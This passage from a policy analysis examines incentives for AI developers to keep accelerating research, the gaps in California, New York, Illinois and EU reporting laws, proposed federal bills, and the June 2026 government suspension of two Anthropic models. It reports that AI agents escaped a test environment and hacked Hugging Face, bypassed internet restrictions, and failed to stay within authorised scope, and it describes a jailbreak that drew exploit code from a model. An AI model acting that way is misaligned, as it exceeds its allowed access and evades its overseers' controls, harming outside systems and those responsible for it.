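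The number of redactions is a poor guide to openness, as an earlier METR review shows. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, while the November team saw far more material that Anthropic might want to keep secret.

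Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a precise account of which methods sped up its research would help a competitor, and a faster competitor could make everyone less safe. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which consideration decided a particular cut. The safety argument is a much weaker reason to withhold the full report from a government that could keep it confidential. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the unredacted version and, following a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper, subpoena Anthropic for the rest of what it knows.

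## Why might a developer not act on what it knows?

A developer that learns its research is speeding up has strong reasons to carry on, even if its managers think the danger is real. The most immediate reason is competition. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped work for three months could lose its whole lead.

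Acceleration is also a commercial asset. Chan and colleagues expect automated AI research to give a company a major competitive edge. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share offering in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Figures that would alarm a regulator might therefore please an investor, who has paid for growth and expects it to continue.

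Telling outsiders about an acceleration can also help competitors, which was part of Anthropic's case for redacting METR's report. Even if rivals learn only that research has doubled in speed, they can infer that some method works and is worth looking for.

Most of the harm would fall on people with no stake in the developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The developer would pay only what courts awarded, and its shareholders could lose no more than the value of their shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing includes little about the risks to anyone other than investors.

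### A race between two companies

A simple game shows how these incentives combine. Companies A and B each choose whether to race or slow down. Together they earn $20 billion a quarter. They split this equally if they move at the same speed, but if only one races, it gets $16 billion and the other gets $4 billion. Each company that races also causes $30 billion a quarter in expected harm, which is the damage from possible disasters multiplied by their probability. Of that $30 billion, A and B each bear $3 billion and outsiders bear $24 billion.

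| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 1, B gets 13 |
| **A races** | A gets 13, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 13 by racing and 10 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 4 each, although each would get 10 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies to the AI companies. When both race, outsiders bear 48 in harm.

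In this example, racing only moves customers from one company to the other. If it also enlarged the market, so that each company earned more than 16 when both raced, both would prefer the race to a joint slowdown and have no reason to want an agreement. Outsiders would still bear the 48.

It is not entirely clear which of these situations the real companies are in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the industry to slow down but calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include the danger that authoritarian states would get ahead and the benefits that AI will bring. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. His answer would show whether competition is what stops him or whether he would not support even a perfectly enforced agreement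 to pause.

### What would make slowing down pay

In the game, a company that races gains 6 in sales and causes 30 in harm, of which it bears 3. If a liability law raised that share to 9, A would get 7 by racing against a rival that slowed down, and 10 by slowing down too. Against a rival that raced, A would lose 2 by racing and get 1 by slowing down. Both companies would therefore slow down without any agreement. Slowing down becomes the better choice once a company bears more than 6, or 20%, of the harm it causes.

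The law would have to cover both companies. If only A were liable, A would slow down and get 1 while B raced and got 13. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, advises policymakers to avoid measures that systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. Existing liability law may also fall short of the 20%. Amodei wants to keep it, but the rules he supports make a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. He and Mowshowitz agree that liability alone can't ensure safety.

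A good reputation could have the same effect as liability if it were worth more than 3 to the company that slowed down. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on something like this. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This probably works better for practices that are easy to adopt than for a slowdown that sets a company back by months. Amodei also thinks this approach works best for the leading company, which gives even a careful developer a reason to stay in front.

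Being able to see that a rival has slowed down does not help by itself. In the table, A does best by racing while B holds back. But if the companies face the choice every quarter, each can slow down on condition that the other does, and race from then on if it catches the other cheating. A cheat gets 13 a quarter until its rival notices and 4 afterwards, compared with a steady 10 for keeping the deal. Let δ be the probability that the race continues for another quarter on the same terms, and d the number of quarters it takes to detect cheating. Keeping the deal pays if

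δ^d ≥ 1/3

With δ at 0.6, the deal holds if detection takes two quarters (0.6² = 0.36) but fails if it takes three (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). Faster progress could lower δ by making each quarter more likely to decide the race. If δ fell to 0.5, a two-quarter delay would also break the deal (0.5² = 0.25). The lab in the earlier example kept its models internal for two quarters.

Detection may be slow. DigiconAsia reports that Anthropic's leaders said in June 2026 that AI training is much easier to conceal than large military infrastructure. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a scheme in which a single auditor tests several developers' models and all of them pause if any model fails. An auditor with access to internal models could shorten the detection delay considerably. The companies would still need legal protection, because competitors who agree to hold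 back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its share offering

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the game, since a developer with a lead loses less by pausing. But if the top companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the condition for a pause will seldom hold.

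This tension predates the policy. According to a 2025 profile reposted by Readwise, Amodei had effectively promised to slow down when he helped found Anthropic. The profile describes him four years later closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion, while his staff hurried to release a model because competitors were about to release theirs.

By autumn 2026, the market expected Anthropic's share offering to raise about $100 billion and value the company at up to $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Revenue had grown from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had also agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, mostly without a right to cancel, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test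 Subjects*. That averages almost $48 billion a year, while annual revenue at the first-half 2026 rate would be about $33 billion. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

These bills make losing customers dangerous, but they are a weaker reason not to slow research. A company can move computing power from research to serving paying customers, one of the uses IFP suggests. Anthropic also had no immediate need for money, since Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand.

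Outside shareholders also cannot easily stop Anthropic's leaders from slowing down. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' returns against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce the wealth of staff who own stock.

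Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. The admission is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic's leaders are, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz's reading is more informative. He took the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but slow down only if the whole industry did.

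### Calls for a joint slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder points out that they wanted the ability to slow this research and did not call for a pause.

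Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the letter, which warns that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Neither the letter nor the endorsement shows that the incentives to race are weak, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would race while sincerely asking for an enforceable joint slowdown. Signing also committed nobody to slow down.

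The letter gives acceleration as its reason, but it appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach probably helped attract signatures. IFP found that the letter offered no specific justification for its claims, and that evidence was still limited on whether partial automation was speeding up AI progress in general.

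Amodei gave both reasons in his essay that September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face breach showed what a more capable swarm might do. He proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which let outsiders check a company's conduct without slowing the company down.

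OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If companies did that, public releases would understate progress even more.

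The coordination Amodei wanted needs governments, and their first responses were discouraging. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI paused training more than once in 2026. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, Axios reported. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*.

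On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

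Each of these decisions followed a failure to control a model, and none of the accounts cites faster research as the cause. The game suggests why a company might act on control failures but not on acceleration. A company whose agents break into someone else's systems faces lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so it bears more of the harm itself. Faster research has no identifiable victim, and it helps the company until something goes wrong.

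OpenAI lost research time to the pauses, but their financial cost is hard to estimate. Shelving a finished model means losing sales, but it need not slow research much, because the company can still use the model internally once it judges that safe.

Anthropic's decision in November to postpone pretraining of its next model is better evidence that a company will slow down because of acceleration. The delay, from November to January, was at least six weeks and was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, but that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related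 work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had already committed to some of this work, since its policy called for stronger security once research had doubled in speed.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's capability index, stopping all progress for six weeks would mean losing about 3 points. The real loss should be smaller because other research continued. Anthropic also, according to Freedom Bunker, paused new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better. That pause may cost it more in sales. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

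Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares, first sold at $83, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. But the rise may have had another cause, because Amodei had also written that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News reports that this pushed down the shares of software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe.

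Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to improve its successors. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The shorter wait may simply be a cautious first test, since he presents these measures as experiments. But the game would also predict a shorter wait from a company that will accept a longer one only if its rivals do too.

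### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Sceptics think the warnings help Anthropic's business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and that it was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control also advertises its power. If all developers slowed down equally, they would tend to keep their current ranking, with Anthropic near the top.

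Rules can also protect incumbents. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating frontier developers would let companies with large legal teams write the rules and shut out newcomers. Willison points out that Anthropic did not sign an open letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Restricting such models would weaken some of Anthropic's cheaper competitors, though the company says it has never advocated a ban.

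The blogger saanyaojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, replies that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. Amodei's proposal also fits badly with the sceptical view that he only wants to shield his company from competition. The rules would exempt smaller companies, leave frontier developers open to lawsuits even if they complied, and let states impose stricter requirements. A company with only that aim would probably ask for protection from lawsuits and a single, weak national standard. Still, a small company that caught up with the leaders would have to meet rules the leaders had helped to shape.

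Showing that Anthropic benefits from a warning does not refute it, because a profitable warning can also be sincere and correct. What a company gives up is better evidence of what it believes. By that standard, the November delay is stronger evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the essays are, and the February revision is evidence against it. Karpf and Amodei agree on more than their tone suggests. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and he wants binding rules like those for aircraft and medicines.

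## What must developers tell governments, and what do the laws leave out?

Several governments had written binding rules before Amodei asked for more. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require frontier developers to report on the dangers of their most capable models, and all of these rules cover at least some models that a company uses only internally. The three state laws don't require a developer to report how fast its research is moving or how much of the work AI does. The EU rules come closer to requiring this, though it is unclear how far they apply to a model that the company doesn't release.

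### Who must report, and to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments.

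The rule for internal use is looser. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. They are confidential. The office does not receive the test scores or logs behind them, and the act gives it no power to inspect those records.

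New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois followed in July with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit.

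The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the European and American rules.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Large developers active in New York, defined much as in California | Same thresholds as California | Providers of systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations |
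| Reports on internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Summary of risk assessments every quarter | As in California, but the agency must agree to a different schedule | High-level framework; detailed model report once a model counts as on the market |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents at any stage of a model's life |
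| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general also gets incident reports | European Commission's AI Office |
| Outside checks | None in the act | No independent verification | Yearly private audit; state sees a redacted report | Officials can request documents and evaluate models |
| Research automation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Model report covers use in developing other models |
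| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Some of the New York entries are less certain than the rest. The reporting duties come from Kwon and Casper, who described them two months before the final amendment. The fines are the ones that, according to Mondaq, the governor announced to replace the $10 million and $30 million in the original text.

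The Illinois audit starts in 2028. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying or note-taking. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit covers compliance with the act and the quality of the developer's internal controls. An auditor could therefore approve a developer whose research had tripled in speed, if the developer had followed its own framework.

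The state gets only a redacted copy of the audit report, even if the attorney general asks for more. The act doesn't require companies to give the state an unredacted report, though it exempts any that the state holds from public records requests.

### How an acceleration can go unreported

The state laws all define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

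Faster research is not on that list. A developer whose research pace had doubled would have to mention the change only if it judged, in its own assessment, that the speed contributed to one of these dangers. It could then conclude that the risk was low, as Anthropic did in August 2026, and the state would receive a summary of that conclusion.

Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. Under California's definition, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. Without a death or injury, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' breach of Hugging Face only if the breach caused damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

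California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes, so a developer can make acceleration legally relevant by writing it into that framework. If a company's framework promised to tighten security once AI had doubled the company's research speed, the state could enforce the promise. This makes it harder for later managers to drop a cautious company's commitments, but it also gives companies a reason to keep such thresholds vague or leave them out.

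The timing rules suit products better than research tools. Developers in California and New York must describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither state's law defines "extensively." Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, though the company judged each change too small to report. At Anthropic's recent pace, three months of progress adds about 7 points on its capability index, which would have taken roughly six months at the earlier rate.

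Europe's code comes closest to covering research automation. Charnock and colleagues note that a model report must describe how the developer uses the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Whether a purely internal model requires a report is untested. One recital of the AI Act treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that goes into service, and the Act defines putting a system into service to include the provider's own use. On that reading, a company that turns an unreleased model into an internal research agent would have to produce a report.

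But Kwon and Casper also write that for internal-only systems, European officials mainly receive a high-level account of the company's procedures, because the detailed reports apply to models on the market. These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the first is right, officials should learn how an internal research agent is used; otherwise, they may see little beyond general policies and serious incidents.

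New York may be able to close some of these gaps without a new statute. Its new office can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Those rules might define "extensively" or specify what a quarterly summary must contain. California's act gives the state's emergency office much narrower power, mainly to accept equivalent federal incident rules.

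### Needing jurisdiction to get the facts

An agency normally works out whether an activity falls under its authority, then demands documents, checks compliance and punishes violations. Kwon and Casper argue that the first step can fail for internal models. To establish jurisdiction, the agency may need to know how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do and how the company uses it. But it can't compel the company to supply those facts until it has jurisdiction.

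The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require covered developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request. But the department would first need to know whom to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as release outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of the bill, without being found out or affected by the ban.

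The problem is milder for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Everyone knows that they train frontier models and earn more than $500 million, and a single qualifying model makes a company a frontier developer. But the registers in New York and Illinois identify developers and not their models, so officials may not know which internal models exist, even when they have a right to documents about them.

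A lab that sells nothing could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model and use it only for research. Because it has no revenue, it would not have to send California internal-use summaries. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the act's fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

A law could avoid this circularity by requiring a report whenever a company trains a model above a set size, without waiting for an official to ask. Kwon and Casper also suggest a threshold for the total computing power used to run a model, or triggers based on what the model does, such as work that the organisation relies on. Computing power is easier to verify but is an imperfect guide to danger. Triggers based on use would identify danger more accurately, but they again depend on what the company reports about itself.

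### What a whistleblower can supply

Employees can tell an agency which questions to ask. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through catastrophic risk.

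If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The Illinois General Assembly adopted most of these protections but not the rule on the burden of proof. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protections in New York's law. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches.

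California's AI whistleblower protections for "covered employees" apply only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who plans computing budgets might be the first to notice an acceleration and still fall outside that group. The state's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but neither speeding up research nor failing to report the speedup is a violation.

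An insider can reveal that an undisclosed model exists, that a summary left out an alarming test, or that managers knew a public statement was misleading. A dishonest company would leave these facts out of its routine reports. But one person rarely sees enough to measure a company's pace, which even METR's team found hard.

Routine data can show a trend and let officials compare companies. A missing quarterly report is a warning, but if no whistleblower comes forward, it may mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody dared to speak. Automation could also reduce the number of potential witnesses, if AI agents take over work that used to involve many people.

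### When hiding the facts pays

Suppose concealing a fact is worth G to a company, the chance of detection is p and the fine is F. If the fine is the only cost of getting caught, concealment pays when

G > p × F

The company therefore has a financial reason to report only if the chance of detection is at least G/F. If the gain exceeds the fine, the fine will not deter it even when detection is certain.

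Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 16 minutes of that revenue. At that rate, 3% of a full year's revenue would be about $980 million. The table gives the lowest chance of detection that would deter concealment, assuming the authority always imposes the maximum fine.

| Gain from concealment | $1 million fine | $3 million fine | Fine of 3% of turnover |
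|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 17% | 0.05% |
| $100 million | No chance is enough | No chance is enough | 10% |
| $3 billion | No chance is enough | No chance is enough | No chance is enough |

The last row uses what a company gains by racing for one quarter in the earlier two-company game. If disclosing a fact would cost a company that much, even the European fine would not deter it from hiding the fact.

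A fine based on turnover rises with a company's sales, so it works poorly against a lab with large investments and little revenue. The European cap on fines matters for such a lab because it is never lower than €15 million, though even that would be small beside the value of a research lead. Fixed fines can add up if a company breaks the rules repeatedly. In California, hiding four quarterly summaries could cost a company $4 million, which is still far too little to affect one of Anthropic's size.

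Besides fines, a company caught lying may lose customers and staff, and a listed company may face shareholder lawsuits. Kwon and Casper suggest barring a company from releasing products until it complies internally, or holding executives personally liable for knowing misstatements. A $1 million fine would deter an executive who might have to pay it personally more than it would deter the company. But like fines, these penalties work only if someone detects the violation, which is why Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential.

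Companies may have little reason to lie to a state agency now, because an honest summary has few consequences. The summary is confidential, and the state laws don't let the agency stop internal research based on its contents. If Congress created such a power, companies could lose months of work by reporting honestly. They would have more to gain from hiding information just as the reports became more useful, so lawmakers would need to strengthen detection and penalties at the same time.

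### The bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026, would do more to cover internal models. It would require audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments under uniform national standards, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Because coverage would depend on spending on AI research and development, the bill could apply to a well-funded lab with no sales.

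Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes how the Secretary of Commerce, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", could order a company to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. An order against internal use would be a major change from the state laws. But the Secretary would have to learn of the danger in time to act.

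Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, is reportedly rewriting the bill to add what the state laws lack. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would add disclosure and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would also expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

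If the duty to report begins only when human involvement is slight, much of the acceleration could come before the first report. At Anthropic, humans still supervised the work that Claude led in August 2026, but METR concluded in October that progress had probably doubled. A duty to report the pace of progress and AI's estimated contribution to it would start earlier.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington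 to halt the model.

To justify a halt, the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Acceleration alone would not qualify. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's, and bar every other federal department from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

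Other proposals would prohibit some systems. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar the release of superintelligence, which it defines partly by the ability to accelerate AI research. It would also pause advanced development until a safety agency exists. Enforcing that pause would require much of the same internal evidence as a reporting law. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but Crowell & Moring cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

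### The case for fuller reports, and the objections

Regular reports would help officials decide when to investigate and give them a record for checking a company's later claims. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose internal models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Several of their proposed questions are directly relevant to acceleration, including what share of internal computing goes to these models, how long the models work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

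Companies usually object first on grounds of confidentiality. A report could reveal a new training run long before release, and evidence that a company is moving computing power to internal work could push rivals to do the same. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. As with METR's redactions, these risks are a stronger reason to limit what is published than to limit what officials are told. Charnock and colleagues would also let companies tell regulators some facts immediately and the public after a short delay. A government database would still attract spies, so the agency would need to secure its systems and restrict access to a few people.

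Reporting also costs money, and difficult benchmarks are hard to run reliably. But leading developers already run many of these tests before releasing a model. Governments may find it harder to interpret the results than companies do to produce them. If each review took half a person-year, reviewing five companies every quarter in as much depth as METR's study of Anthropic would take about ten full-time specialists. A government could afford that, and Illinois can already charge developers for administering its act. But the specialists would be hard to recruit because the companies they review would also want to hire them.

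Companies can also game whatever the law measures. They might train models to do well on the chosen tests, or split a large change into small ones that each fall below the reporting threshold. A target for human review could lead an engineer to approve hundreds of changes a day without reading them. Kwon and Casper describe the option of requiring the underlying evaluation data and methods as well as the summary. Officials who also saw how long each review took would notice if engineers were approving more changes but spending only a few seconds on each.

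## What did governments do with the evidence they had in 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two best models, three days after their release, using a power it had never exercised. When METR reported in November that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, no federal agency seems to have responded publicly. Officials can evidently act fast on some kinds of evidence. The year's cases help show whether they held back from acting on acceleration because they lacked facts, means or will.

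### The June suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials had the researchers' report within three days of the release.

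Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone. Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

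The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor, already known flaws.

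Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company stood to benefit from that result, but others with access to the models and the Amazon report could repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also publicly supported Anthropic. If the result is right, officials misjudged the evidence they had.

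Anthropic says that before Fable's release it worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. If so, the government reversed its decision within days because of one finding from an outside company.

### A power that barely fit

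Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence to export something. He cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from a short list of countries, though his order covered every foreign national, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. He also relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

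It is unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights or source code, and the department has held that potential access to a technology is not a release.

The department could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed. The same rules exclude compiled programs from the definition, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from them.

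Rozenshtein finds the government's theory more plausible, at least for answers that contain information needed to build or use a cyberweapon, but he doubts that it justifies blocking all foreign access. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. On 18 June a group of House members wrote to Lutnick that his order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

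The administration's motives were also in doubt. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable hacking abilities. Lutnick may have sincerely feared an attack and still treated Anthropic more harshly because the administration disliked it. Outsiders can't tell without a published standard. The case also shows why IFP warns against measures that penalise caution. Anthropic had held an earlier Mythos model back from wide release, and letting officials test Fable led to a shutdown.

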